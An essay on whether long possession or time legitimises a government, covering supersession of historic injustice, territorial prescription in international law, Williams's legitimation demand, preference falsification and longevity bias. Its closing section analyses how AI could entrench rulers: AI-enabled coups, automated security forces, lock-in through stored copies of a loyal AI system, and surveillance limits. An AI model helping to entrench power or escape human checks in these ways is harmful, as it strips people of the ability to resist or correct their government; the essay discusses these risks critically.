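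Someone might accept all this and still want governments to deny publicly that supersession ever happens, so that fewer people attempt a seizure in the hope that it will become legitimate. Waldron compares this to hanging an innocent man to deter murderers. If the children at the waterhole are entitled to drink, G may not let them go thirsty to discourage the next invasion.

This is a good answer where deterrence would harm innocent people, but denying that a government has the right to rule need not harm them. Other states can refuse to recognize a conqueror's rule over a province as lawful while insisting that every child born there has a home there. The incentive objection is therefore much stronger against letting conquerors gain a right to rule than against letting settlers' grandchildren keep their houses.

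Making the wrongdoer pay also reduces his reward. Caleb Harrison's *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution* distinguishes a claim to get a thing back from a claim to reparation for its loss, and argues that only the first can be superseded. Lambrecht (2025), in *Supersession-Proof Reparations*, gives the example of a stolen bicycle. A thief who returns it after a month also owes the owner her bus fares, and a thief who has destroyed it still owes her money and an apology. Lambrecht thinks Harrison is wrong to base the claim to reparation on the harm the victim suffers. Most descendants of people who lost their land would never have been born without that loss, because their parents would have met other people, so it is hard to say that the loss left them worse off. Lambrecht therefore bases the claim on the wrong itself, whether or not it harmed the claimant.

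A more troubling problem is that the wrongdoer may have caused the change that helps him. Waldron accepts this consequence. A rule that thirsty people may drink applies however they became thirsty, and he says that anyone who wants an exception for wrongdoing must show that the rule in question contains one. On his view, supersession may validate the outcome of successful ethnic cleansing if the expelled people have no real prospect of returning, a result he calls challenging and perhaps distressing. Luoma and Moore describe "tragic limit cases" in which so few of a people survive that they can no longer govern their territory, which means that a more thorough crime leaves the conqueror in a better position.

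Rules about who may govern do seem to contain the exception Waldron asks for. Suppose a usurper imprisons or exiles everyone else who knows how to run a ministry, then argues that he must stay because nobody could replace him. His subjects might be wise to leave him in office for a time, but he has gained no right to remain. He ought to release his prisoners and let others learn the work.

Waldron considers two other kinds of change. People's attachments can change, as settlers grow fond of the land while exiles build lives elsewhere and may come to need it less. The balance of force can also change, and Hume thought it had to become stable before people could agree to respect one another's possessions. Waldron points out that settlers who rely on this second argument cannot complain of injustice when their opponents use force too, because that force also helps determine the eventual balance.

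He attaches several caveats to the whole theory. Circumstances may not change in the wrongdoer's favour, and may instead make the injustice worse. Victims may still deserve apologies and at least symbolic compensation. The settlements differ from his waterhole example because every settler lives within a day's walk of a state that would take him in. He also says he is "far from adamant" that his analysis is right.

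### A province after 5, 50 and 150 years

Suppose Lowmark is a self-governing country of 400,000 people. Its larger neighbour, Arden, invades without provocation, drives out 100,000 Lowmarkers and gives their farms to 50,000 settlers. The Lowmarkers who remain live under Arden's laws but cannot vote.

| Years | What has changed | Land and homes | Arden's right to govern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Very little. The settlers came as adults and can go home. Most exiles are alive and their farms are intact. | The exiles recover their farms. Arden pays to move the settlers. | None. Arden should withdraw. |
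| 50 | Most people of settler descent were born in Lowmark. Exiles expelled as children survive. A city covers many of the farms. | Those born there may stay. Exiles may return, to their own farms where these exist and with compensation where they do not. | None. Arden must keep essential services running while it hands over power. |
| 150, if everyone has become an equal citizen | The families have intermarried. The exiles' descendants are settled elsewhere and no longer seek to return. | Present holdings mostly stand. Arden may still owe an apology and some payment. | Yes, provided that all the inhabitants can freely choose and remove the government. |
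| 150, if Lowmarkers still cannot vote | The settlers' descendants have no other home, but the political exclusion is the same as in the first year. | Nobody has to leave, though the land may need fairer division. | None. The wrong is happening now. |

The fiftieth year is the hardest case. If only the Lowmarkers choose the new government, people who have lived there all their lives will have no say in it. If all the present residents choose, Arden may win the vote because it expelled its opponents and moved in its supporters. Letting the surviving exiles vote as well would reduce this advantage but not remove it.

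Burke would recognise both versions of the last date, since he thought time had blended conquerors and conquered in Norman England but not in Ireland. Simmons would disagree with part of the third row, since he would ask whether the exiles' descendants ever gave up their claim to a fair share of the land. Locke would object only if the inhabitants had never been free to refuse.

The example also shows why people mistake the effect of changed circumstances for the effect of time. Some changes necessarily take time, such as a generation growing up knowing no other home, and Waldron agrees that the changes in New Zealand depended on the passing of generations. The passing of a century is therefore a fair sign that much has changed, but one still has to check whether it has.

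The supersession argument is much weaker for a usurper who takes over his own country than for Arden's settlers. He moves nobody off the land, so no new population depends on his staying. His subjects come to rely on the laws, the courts and the currency, but a new government could keep all three unless removing him caused the whole state to collapse. Similarly, the stranded children need water from the waterhole, but no particular family has to control it.

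### How states gain territory by possessing it

International law treats some long possession as a source of title. The leading case is the Island of Palmas arbitration of 1928. The United States claimed the island, which lies between the Philippines and Indonesia, because Spain had discovered it and ceded the Philippines in 1898. The Netherlands had exercised authority there through local rulers since about 1700. The arbitrator, Max Huber, decided for the Netherlands. He held that a continuous and peaceful display of sovereignty is as good as a title, and noted that Spain had not protested.

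Huber also separated the creation of a right from its continued existence. Sixteenth-century law decides whether discovery gave Spain any right. But to keep a right, a state must meet the conditions that the law sets as it develops, and by the nineteenth century those included effective occupation. Waldron's theory has much the same structure, except that for Huber the circumstance that changed was the law.

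In the Chamizal arbitration of 1911, the United States claimed by prescription about 600 acres of Mexican land that the Rio Grande had left on the Texas side when it moved south. El Paso had grown over the land, but the commissioners rejected the claim because Mexico had repeatedly objected through diplomatic channels. They did not blame Mexico for failing to occupy the land, because trying to do so would probably have led to violence. A landowner in England usually has to sue to stop the limitation period from running, but a state with no court to sue in can do so by sending a letter of protest. The commissioners divided the tract between the two countries, but the United States rejected the award. Mexico recovered most of the land only in the 1960s, when several thousand residents had to move.

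The International Court of Justice has been reluctant to say that prescription exists between states. In a 1999 case, Namibia relied on the Masubia people's long use of an island in the Chobe River. The Court found that they had farmed the island, but not on behalf of a state, so it did not have to decide whether prescription was possible. In 2008 the Court awarded the rock of Pedra Branca to Singapore, although Malaysia's predecessor had originally owned it. Singapore had acted as sovereign there for decades without protest, and in 1953 an official of Malaysia's predecessor had written that it did not claim the rock. The Court explained this as a transfer shown by the conduct of both sides.

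### Why a conqueror cannot wait for title

None of this now helps a state that takes territory by force. Conquest could give good title until the early twentieth century, and states do not reopen those old cases. The United Nations Charter of 1945 prohibited the use of force against another state's territory, and in 1970 the General Assembly declared that no state should recognise territorial gains made by force. The Soviet Union annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940, and many Western governments never accepted the annexation. Waldron notes that when the three countries broke away in 1991, they claimed to be restoring a sovereignty that had existed all along, though other states' reactions varied.

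In July 2024 the International Court of Justice applied the rule to an occupation that had lasted 57 years. Its non-binding advisory opinion concluded, by eleven votes to four, that Israel's continued presence in the occupied Palestinian territory was unlawful and had to end as rapidly as possible. The judges reasoned that occupation is by nature temporary, cannot transfer sovereignty, and keeps the same legal status however long it lasts. They thought the length of this occupation made matters worse, since the Palestinians had gone without self-determination throughout.

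The Court was also stricter than Waldron about land and homes. It said that Israel should evacuate all the settlers, return land taken since 1967 and let displaced Palestinians return to where they had lived, with compensation where returning property was materially impossible. That exception is narrower than supersession because it only excuses an occupier from doing the impossible, without making the occupation just. The opinion did not separately discuss settlers born in the territory.

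Two rulings in 2025 followed the same approach. In May the Court decided a dispute over Mbanié, a small island that Gabon's soldiers had taken from Equatorial Guinea in 1972. It held that Spain's title had passed to Equatorial Guinea at independence in 1968. Gabon relied mainly on a 1974 document, but the Court did not accept it as a binding treaty, and holding the island for half a century did not give Gabon title either. In October a second advisory opinion on the Palestinian territory repeated that occupation gives Israel no sovereignty, but held that Israel still has a government's duty to ensure that the population has food, water and other essentials.

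States can refuse to recognise a conqueror and still treat some acts done under him as valid. In a 1971 opinion on Namibia, which South Africa was holding unlawfully, the International Court of Justice said that states should still accept registrations of births, deaths and marriages, because ignoring them would hurt only the inhabitants. This protects what people have come to rely on without granting the ruler any recognition.

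The law is far more lenient towards someone who seizes power in his own country than towards a conqueror. Federico Tinoco took over Costa Rica in a coup in 1917 and fell about two years later. In a 1923 arbitration, William Howard Taft, then Chief Justice of the United States, held that Tinoco's regime had been a real government because it had controlled the country, even though Britain had never recognised it. The African Union now suspends governments that come to power by coup, but most states still deal with whoever is in control. Hume had ranked conquest slightly above usurpation as a source of title. Modern law reverses this order. A usurper can usually represent his country abroad within months of seizing power, while a conqueror gains no title however long he holds the territory.

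## When a government produces the acceptance it relies on

Other states may have dealings with a usurper within months, but in Hume's account he gains a right to rule at home only once his subjects regard him as lawful. Burke also gave weight to acceptance when he described an old constitution as the choice of many generations. Hume knew that rulers teach their subjects to be loyal, but he did not say whether such loyalty should count in the rulers' favour. The English philosopher Bernard Williams (1929–2003) proposed a principle for deciding this.

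### What a state owes the people it coerces

Williams's *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005) starts from what he calls the first political question of how to secure order, protection, safety, trust and the conditions of cooperation. People have to answer it before they can settle any other political question, and they have to keep answering it as circumstances change. A state that fails to answer it has no legitimacy. But imposing order is not enough to make a state legitimate, because a reign of terror also does that, and people wanted order to escape terror.

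The state must also meet what Williams calls the basic legitimation demand, which means offering an acceptable justification of its power to each of its subjects. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. The power to coerce people does not by itself justify coercing them.
2. If A coerces B and also says that B would be wrong to fight back, A claims to be doing something more than overpowering B.
3. That claim calls for a justification that A can give to B.
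4. A state makes this claim about everyone it calls a subject.
5. So it owes a justification to every one of them.

The Spartans made no such claim about the Helots, the people they held in servitude. They openly treated the Helots as enemies, and in at least one period Spartan officials renewed a declaration of war on them when taking office. Helots who revolted were therefore simply fighting back. By contrast, a state that calls people its subjects but doesn't protect them tells them not to revolt without being able to give them a reason.

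Some critics say that Williams relies on a moral principle in what he presents as a claim about the nature of politics. Hall (2015), in *Bernard Williams and the basic legitimation demand*, argues that these critics misdescribe the demand. The dispute matters less here because a ruler who rejects the demand and relies openly on force no longer claims a right to rule.

Williams lets the standard for an acceptable justification vary with time and place, and he thinks some non-liberal states have been legitimate. A medieval king might have satisfied his subjects by naming his ancestors. But Williams holds that once people ask whether a hierarchy is legitimate, its existence alone cannot justify it. Burke's claim that the constitution's "sole authority" was its great age would therefore fail as a justification once a reformer asked for one.

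If a ruler could prove his legitimacy just by showing that his subjects were contented, he could use his police to make them contented. Under Williams's critical theory principle, acceptance of a justification does not count if the coercive power being justified produced that acceptance. This removes the acceptance as evidence of legitimacy, but it does not show that the government is illegitimate. Similarly, a court ignores testimony from a witness the defendant bribed, but other evidence may still show that the defendant is innocent.

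### The conqueror's great-grandchildren

Hume's "Of the Original Contract" describes how a people comes to accept a conqueror. Suppose a family takes a country by force and holds it for eighty years.

1. At first the people obey from fear and necessity. Nobody thinks the conqueror has a right to rule, so there is no acceptance to assess.
2. The conqueror watches for the first signs of revolt and suppresses them.
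3. Children grow up who have never known another ruler, and custom leads them to regard his family as lawful.
4. If someone asks them why, they say that the family has ruled for a very long time.
5. The family has ruled for a very long time because it forced their great-grandparents to obey.

The subjects thus accept the family because of a fact that the family created by force. Hume admits this, and says that power continues to support such a government after it is established. Under Williams's principle, acceptance does not count if force produced it. In that case, so far as the family's claim rests on acceptance, it is no stronger after eighty years than it was in the first month.

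A defender of Hume can reply that force only kept the family in power long enough for habit to produce acceptance. Two conscripts might both end up loving the army, one because he discovered that he enjoyed the work and the company, and the other because his sergeant beat him until he stopped complaining and eventually stopped wanting to. The state forced both men to enlist, but force damaged only the second man's judgment. Many of Augustus's subjects may have resembled the first conscript, because they had lived through civil war and could compare it with the peace that followed.

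Hume's evidence includes both sorts of acceptance. He says that in most of the world, a man who preached that government rests on consent would soon be imprisoned for sedition, unless his friends had already locked him up as mad. The friends' reaction suggests a sincere belief that nobody had to enforce, while the magistrate's suggests that rulers were protecting that belief from argument. Hume uses both reactions to show what mankind thinks about allegiance, but nobody knows what the friends would have thought if magistrates had left such preachers alone for a century.

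Hume's argument from the need for order still holds, because it doesn't depend on approval. But it only gives the subjects a reason to avoid a civil war. They would no longer have that reason if they could replace the conqueror's great-grandson peacefully, whereas a title to rule would still give him a claim to stay.

### Schools, anthems and indoctrination

Every government shapes what its subjects believe. Its schools teach a national history, its judges sit under a coat of arms and its children sing an anthem. If this influence were enough to disqualify people's acceptance of their government, no acceptance would count anywhere, even in a democracy. Williams calls his principle sound but admits it is hard to decide when coercive power has "produced" a belief.

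*Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* (Aytac 2022) discusses a test that Bernard Williams suggested in *Truth and Truthfulness*. If a woman learns that she accepts a moral claim only because somebody's power made her accept it, she has no reason to go on accepting it. Suppose Anna's school taught her to be loyal to her republic because its courts are fair, and Boris's school taught him to be loyal to his king because the royal family descends from the sun. Both then discover that a ministry wrote their textbooks to keep them obedient. Anna can sit in a courtroom and see how the judges behave, and she may decide that her school was right, but Boris has no comparable way to check whether the royal family descends from the sun.

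The word "sole" makes this test lenient, because a government that lied to its people for decades but also repaired the roads would have given them at least one independent reason to accept it. Anna's position is also less secure than it looks, because she may have learned what a fair court is from the same textbook.

Aytac thinks the principle disqualifies too much. Drawing on psychological research into social identity, he argues that people sometimes accept a state because its power over *others* has become part of how they see themselves. A clerk in an imperial capital, for instance, might be loyal because he is proud of the empire. The state's coercive power produced his loyalty, but the state did not coerce him into it. Aytac would therefore narrow the principle to exclude only acceptance that depends on the domination of the person who accepts. The clerk's loyalty would then count,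 but it would not help justify the empire to the people of its provinces, who are owed a justification of their own.

Schools are still a hard case for this narrower version. Aytac points out that indoctrination through compulsory schooling depends on threats, since the state can punish parents who keep their children at home. But most democracies also make schooling compulsory, so compulsion alone doesn't distinguish indoctrination from ordinary education. We also have to look at what the school teaches and whether pupils can hear anything else.

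It helps to ask whether people could have heard the case against their government. Williams says liberals value free speech in the first instance because citizens need to know whether the state is meeting the basic legitimation demand. For *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2018), Chen and Yang gave people in China access to an uncensored internet and followed them for 18 months. Access alone did not lead them to look for politically sensitive news. But when the researchers temporarily encouraged some of them to read it, those people kept reading it afterwards, and their knowledge, beliefs and political attitudes changed substantially and lastingly.

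Some of these people's earlier views had therefore lasted only because they had not read the news. A year of foreign newspapers might change a Dane's opinion of Denmark too, so this does not prove that coercion produced those views. But the Danish government had not kept the newspapers from him. The experiment also shows why lifting a ban may not be enough to make acceptance informed. People who have never read the banned news may not know that they would want it, so a government could end censorship and still benefit from it for years.

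None of these tests gives a sharp cutoff, but they suggest that the more a government has done to stop people from hearing and making objections, the less their acceptance should count. A coronation is harmless if republicans can protest outside the abbey and print their reasons in the next day's paper, but more suspect if the police arrested them the night before.

### People who only pretend to accept

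The critical theory principle concerns people who sincerely accept their government, but some people only pretend to. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) uses the term preference falsification for publicly expressing a preference that differs from one's private preference.

In his model, each person weighs what she will gain or suffer for being seen to support a side, which depends on how many others support it, against the discomfort of pretending. She ignores which side would govern better, because her one voice will hardly affect the result. So she joins the opposition only when enough others have joined to make honesty worth the risk, and she needs fewer of them if she hates the government more.

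Suppose ten people all privately want their government gone. Two of them would protest if they saw one other person protesting. Of the other eight, one would need to see two people protesting, the next three, and so on up to nine. Nobody protests, because nobody will go first. Then one of the first pair loses her temper over the price of bread and goes out alone. The other joins her, which is enough for the person who needed two, and soon all ten are in the street, though their private opinions of the government have barely changed.

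Kuran credits Hume with the idea that the power to rule depends on collective sentiment. Kuran's model also fits Hume's usurper, whose soldiers may keep him in power because each mistakes the others' feigned loyalty for real loyalty.

His main example is Iran. In September 1977, sixteen months before the monarchy fell, the CIA judged the Shah's position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately doubted in the spring of 1978 that it could succeed. As late as December, his aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out the following April. Four years before the revolution, the Shah had founded a single political party, and most prominent Iranians had hurried to join. Many later said they had resented it.

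Kuran notes that people who served a fallen government have good reason to say they did so unwillingly, so their later accounts may be falsified too. The same doubt applies to Hume's story of the hated usurper and the returning prince. The prince has an army with him, so people would be prudent to cheer him whatever they thought. Hume tells us what the people feel, but an observer in the crowd would not know whether they had been pretending before, were pretending now, or both.

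Kuran also chose revolutions that had taken everyone by surprise. These cases show that a calm country may be full of hidden opposition, but not how common this is. Many calm countries may be calm because their people are content.

Researchers have tried to measure the difference with list experiments. They show one group a list of harmless statements and ask how many they agree with, but not which ones. A second group gets the same list with a sensitive statement added, such as "I support the government". If the first group agrees with 2 statements on average and the second with 2.6, about 60 per cent of people support the government, and nobody has had to say whether they do.

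In China, surveys that ask directly regularly find support for the Communist Party above 90 per cent. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* used list experiments and put support between 50 and 70 per cent, which the researchers regard as an upper bound. Even the lower figure is half the population. *Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang 2022) also found that people overstate their trust in the central government, but that a majority do trust it. The gap was much smaller in Russia, where Frye and colleagues estimated support for Vladimir Putin at about 80 per cent, compared with 87 per cent when they asked directly.

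Researchers disagree about how to measure preference falsification and how common it is. *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (2025) reports that recent evidence suggests it may be less common than scholars have assumed, and that ordinary questions may sometimes work better than list experiments. But *Lying or Believing?* (Jiang and Yang, 2015) compared answers to a survey that was under way in Shanghai when a major political purge began there in 2006, and found that expressed support rose dramatically after the purge. In an experiment in Kazakhstan, *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) found that people who believe they are under digital surveillance are less willing to express political views.

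Silence is therefore weak evidence of acceptance wherever people have reason to be afraid. But these surveys also suggest that authoritarian governments can have a great deal of sincere support. Where they do, showing that some people pretend does not settle whether the sincere support should count. For that, we have to return to Williams's problem of how the government obtained it.

### Whether age alone makes things seem better

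Hume thought that antiquity always makes people believe in a government's right to rule. Psychologists have tested a more general version of this idea. They call it *existence bias* when people judge something good merely because it exists, and *longevity bias* when people judge it better the longer it has existed. According to an abstract quoted in *Status Quo Institution Bias*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, experiments published in 2009 found that people rate an existing arrangement above an alternative, and that they find a shape more attractive when told it is common.

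In 2010 the psychologists Scott Eidelman, Jennifer Pattershall and Christian Crandall followed this with five studies of longevity, designing the later ones to rule out explanations that the earlier ones had left open. The University of Arkansas's *Longer is Better?* describes the studies.

| What participants judged | What the researchers varied | What might still explain the result |
|---|---|---|
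| Two possible university degree requirements | Which one was already in force, and for how long | People fear what they might lose by a change |
| Acupuncture | How long people had practised it (four versions) | A treatment that has lasted probably works |
| A painting | Its age | It has lasted because other people admired it |
| A live oak tree | Its age | The same |
| A piece of chocolate | Whether the brand had been on sale for 3 years or 73 | See below |

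Greater age led to higher ratings in all five studies. In the last one, everybody tasted the same chocolate. When the researchers asked for reasons, people mentioned taste, texture and smell, but nobody mentioned the age of the brand or other people's opinion of it. Those who thought the brand was older said that taste had mattered more to their rating. The researchers concluded that age had influenced people's judgments without being part of their reasoning.

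The university reports only the direction of these differences, so they show that age affects people's judgments but not by how much. The chocolate study is also compatible with Burke's idea that age is evidence of quality. A brand that has sold for 73 years has presumably pleased many customers, and a person unsure of her own palate might reasonably take that as a sign of quality, even if she did not mention it afterwards.

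Other experiments have used social institutions. In *Perceived system longevity increases system justification and the legitimacy of inequality* (2013), researchers showed people a timeline on which the foundations of capitalism looked either older or more recent. Those who saw the older version thought capitalism more legitimate. A second study varied the stated age of the Indian caste system, and both Indians and Americans judged it more favourably when it seemed older. A habit of deferring to the system is unlikely to explain the American result, since most of the American participants had presumably never lived under one.

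Later research makes Hume's "always" look too strong. In two studies reported in *Change resistance moderates existence and longevity biases* (2016), people who resist change preferred things that were old or common, while people who welcome change significantly preferred the opposite. The paper also reanalyses earlier data on longevity bias and finds that the Americans who had favoured a long-standing practice were the more Republican ones. *Implications Of Longevity Bias For Explaining, Evaluating, And Responding To Social Inequality* (Blanchar and Eidelman, 2021) likewise reports that people differ in how readily they treat something's age as a sign that it is right, and that those who do this more also see social inequality as more legitimate.

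A much larger dataset supports part of this. Brandt and Reyna, in *Individual Differences in the Resistance to Social Change and Acceptance of Inequality*, analysed answers from 144,367 people in 27 European countries. People who resist social change thought their country's system more legitimate, whether or not the country was relatively equal. But the study measured people's general attitude to change, not their reaction to an institution's age.

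These findings support Hume on one point, since people do approve of things for being old, often without noticing. They test his mechanism less directly, because in his account subjects become attached to a ruling family by obeying it all their lives, whereas these participants read a date and gave a rating a few minutes later. If reading a date is enough, a government might gain some approval by exaggerating its age. Hume's story of how the French princes invented a respectable founding for Hugh Capet's dynasty suggests that people have long suspected this.

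The experiments cannot settle whether an old government has a right to rule. Tworek and Cimpian, who study why people infer that what is common is good, point out that slavery and child labour were common through much of history. The caste study gives a similar reason not to infer that a system is good from its age. The caste system treated the people at the bottom the same way whichever date participants read, so those who read the older date cannot have rated it higher because the system itself was any better.

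The experiments don't refute Hume either. If he was only explaining why people feel loyal, as Hardin thinks, the experiments add detail to his explanation. If a ruler's authority comes from general acceptance, as Sagar thinks, finding out why people accept him doesn't remove that authority. But the experiments weaken any argument that treats people's approval of an old government as independent evidence that it is good, since many of them would have approved of it just because it was old.

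Longevity bias might help Hume answer Williams. If people tend to like old things, then part of their loyalty to an old dynasty comes from human nature and not from the dynasty's police. But the police may be why the dynasty is old. A brand of chocolate can last for 73 years only if customers keep choosing it, but a dynasty can last that long by preventing its subjects from choosing anyone else.

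## Would either doctrine approve an AI-backed government that lasts?

A dynasty that stops its subjects from choosing anyone else has always needed many people to help it. Soldiers had to be willing to fire on crowds, clerks had to keep the files, and taxpayers had to pay for both. An AI-backed government, which relies on AI systems for much of its force, administration or information, might need far fewer of these people. If it could stay in power as long as it liked, Hume's and Burke's doctrines would seem to have an alarming result:

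1. A government that lasts long enough becomes legitimate.
2. AI could make any government last long enough.
3. So AI could make any government legitimate.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The first premise is cruder than anything Hume or Burke held, since Hume denied that time gave a title to a ruler whose subjects still hated him, and Burke denied that time could give anyone a right to oppress. But both wrote when it was hard for a bad government to last, and neither had to say how much his doctrine relied on that difficulty. The second premise is a prediction, and researchers disagree about it.

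### What rulers have needed from their subjects

Even harsh governments have usually had to give their people something. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this is because states depend on their citizens, mainly for taxes, soldiers and officials. A state that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs a mass army has a reason to extend political rights. They say the need to invest in education and the rule of law helped turn South Korea and Taiwan from autocracies into democracies after two generations. States funded by oil depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less.

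If AI did most of the work in an economy, a government could live on taxes from AI profits, much as an oil state lives on oil revenue. It could also automate its police and army, which would remove two restraints that Kulveit and colleagues identify in human security forces: a government cannot do too much harm to the population it recruits from, and individual soldiers and officers can refuse orders.

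*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, makes the same point about dictators. Today they rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who therefore keep some power. AI systems loyal to one person could replace them. Strikes would lose much of their force if machines could do the strikers' jobs, and the ruler could eventually replace even the supporters who had helped him. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, expects the rich and powerful to have less reason to support public education once they no longer need an educated workforce.

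### How ten years might become a hundred and fifty

A regime can rarely be sure that its human supporters will stay loyal. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that it could be surer of AI, because it could save a copy of a perfectly loyal system and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) summarises a more detailed argument by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman that a dominant power could give an AI system the goal of enforcing a particular constitution, give it the power to do so, and store copies in several places. Later systems might drift from the original goal as they learned, so the government could reload the first version to check them. The essay compares this to a Supreme Court that could call up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton whenever it disagreed about the American Constitution.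 Paine thought governing beyond the grave was ridiculous and impossible, but this argument suggests that AI could make it possible.

Lock-in usually means a state of affairs that becomes very hard to change for a very long time. The essay argues that a government can achieve it in stages. Suppose its leaders can secure power for 10 years and use that time to make another 20 years very likely. They use those 20 years to secure 40 more, and those 40 to secure another 80. After these four stages they have ruled for 150 years. If each stage has a 90 per cent chance of success, they have about a 66 per cent chance of getting that far.

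The essay's author is not confident that lock-in will happen. But the worry about Hume and Burke applies even to regimes that eventually end. Hume thought a century "scarce sufficient" to remove people's scruples about a new government, and Burke required far less time to establish some rights. Arguing that no regime can be permanent may therefore do little to weaken the second premise.

### Why such a government might still fall

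Some of the best reasons for doubt concern surveillance. A system that predicts who will cause trouble needs a threshold for treating someone as a risk. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue that a low threshold punishes innocent people and provokes a backlash, while a high one misses real opponents. They imagine a system that is 99 per cent accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It will probably catch nearly all ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people. The police must then ignore the alerts or investigate thousands of people needlessly.

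Anastasopoulos and Lian say that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. That seems too strong, because a second test that made its mistakes independently of the first would reduce the 10,000 to about 100, and AI could review the remaining cases without tiring. Their other arguments are harder to answer. People who know what the system looks for will change their behaviour, so its training examples are always out of date. Local officials also give it whatever information makes them look good. In 2022, officials in the Chinese province of Henan reportedly turned bank depositors' covid health codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest, which showed the public that officials could manipulate the system.

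Fear creates a further problem for the ruler, which political scientists call the dictator's dilemma, because frightened people hide what they think. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2026) model this dilemma in *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* and note that heavy repression makes it hard for a ruler's opponents, as well as the ruler himself, to tell how popular he is. His subjects' silence may therefore also protect him, as silence protected Hume's usurper from his own soldiers.

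Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, report that recorded incidents of dissent in China have kept rising while digital surveillance has grown. Many protests concern unpaid wages, seized land or pollution, and censorship does not remove those grievances. But a protest about wages need not threaten the government, so protests can increase even under a very secure regime. Carrozza and colleagues also stress that Chinese surveillance still works through neighbourhood committees, local officials and police stations. They think AI does more for governments that are still becoming authoritarian, because these can now buy equipment that substitutes for part of the system China took decades to build.

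Iran is a grimmer example. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe how street cameras failed to make women obey the dress code or to keep millions of people at home in January 2026. The government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and may have killed more than thirty thousand people. This counts against the idea that surveillance can prevent revolt. It is less reassuring about automated force, because the government still needed men willing to shoot, some of them from abroad, and machines would be easier to find.

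AI might also make states poorer or weaker. In an economic model by Gomes (2026), a deeply autocratic government can coexist with rapid progress in AI if its surveillance works well. If surveillance works poorly, greater repression comes with a decline in AI, output and welfare. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) warn that a state could use AI to dominate society, or could lose authority because private groups have powerful AI of their own.

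Finally, the machines might not keep obeying the ruler. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because rulers cannot threaten a machine or appeal to its honour, and because people whom AI has made redundant will become disaffected. But a machine doesn't need to feel loyal if the ruler can rely on it to obey. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) points out that steering the behaviour of one AI system is already difficult, and that steering many generations of them would presumably be harder. If a ruler made his systems' goals impossible to change, he would also be unable to correct a mistake in them.

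*MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of a book by the philosopher William MacAskill, adds that things that do not die still change. Firms, cities and nations can outlive everyone in them, yet their values shift, and old software stops working properly as its surroundings change. A ruler could respond by restoring his saved copy, but a copy from the regime's first year would contain no information about the weapons, slang and grievances of its ninetieth year. Each time he updated the copy, he would risk changing its loyalties.

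So nobody has shown that AI could make every government last, but the possibility that it could keep some very bad governments in power for a century or two is much harder to dismiss. Most of the evidence that such governments are weak comes from ones that still depend on human guards and officials, and the second premise is about governments that do not.

### What AI would disturb in Hume and Burke

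Hume's maxim that force is always on the side of the governed already allowed for a despot who had won over his guards. With automated guards, he would not have to win over anybody, except perhaps the engineers. A government with human guards can last a century only if at least some armed men in every generation think it worth defending. If machines guarded it instead, its age would be weaker evidence of what people think of it, because it would show mainly that the machines had worked. Hume also let people resist intolerable oppression, but that right would give little protection to people who had no chance of succeeding.

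Hume and Burke both assumed that rulers die. Burke's best argument for the heirs of a usurper is that they have done nothing wrong. *Persistent Path-Dependence* argues that death naturally limits entrenched power, and gives the example of a Stalin who trained an AI to imitate him and filled the army, the police and the Politburo with copies. After 150 years the man who committed the crime, or something very like him, would still be in office, so there would be no innocent heir for Burke to defend. On Hume's account, though, this ruler would have a stronger claim than the Roman emperors, who had no settled rule of succession, because he would never need a successor.

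Burke also assumed that institutions improve as many people adjust them. He wrote in the *Reflections* that a state with no means of changing has no means of preserving itself, a line Carvalho uses as the epigraph to his paper on AI. A constitution enforced by saved copies of one AI system might prove Burke wrong by surviving unchanged. But it would then lose Burke's presumption in its favour, because he valued old institutions for the corrections people had made to them.

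An AI administration could instead adjust its rules constantly in response to complaints. This is closer to what Burke admired and might serve people without votes better than the unreformed House of Commons did. However, thousands of copies of one system are likely to make the same mistake at the same time, whereas judges in different centuries tended to make different ones. People also need to be able to tell when an adjustment has failed, and to insist on another.

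The last assumption is that rivals can protest, as Mexico did over the Chamizal tract. Kulveit and colleagues expect that a state with sufficiently advanced AI could predict unrest and stop it before it put any pressure on the government. Such a state's possession would go unchallenged, but that would not be evidence that people had no complaints.

### Whether to count years or generations

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. A government might then face as many upheavals in a decade as earlier governments faced in a century. Its supporters could say that a decade in power had given it the same title to rule that earlier governments earned over a century.

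They would have a poor case under Hume's theory. People become attached to a ruler by living under him, and better computers don't make them form habits faster. The paper makes a similar point about decisions. If technology speeds up tenfold and people do not, they have as little time to decide about each advance as if technology had kept its old pace but everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

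The argument is stronger under Burke's idea of presumption, because the evidence for a constitution comes from the number and variety of crises it has survived. But people learn from a crisis only if they have time to notice the damage and change something. In the paper's thought experiment, where the twentieth century runs at ten times its actual speed, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. A government that survived several crises at that speed might have been lucky.

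Generations seem a better measure than years, since Hume's mechanism needs people who have never known another ruler, and Waldron's argument about the waterhole relies on children who had no part in the original wrong. AI could make this measure unreliable too. If it helped medicine greatly extend people's lives, a century might pass with most of the usurper's first victims still alive and objecting. *Persistent Path-Dependence* also expects that the population of a future dictatorship would probably endorse its leader, because he could have designed their preferences. The approval of twenty such generations would give him no stronger claim to rule than the approval of one, since he would have settled their opinion of him before they were born.

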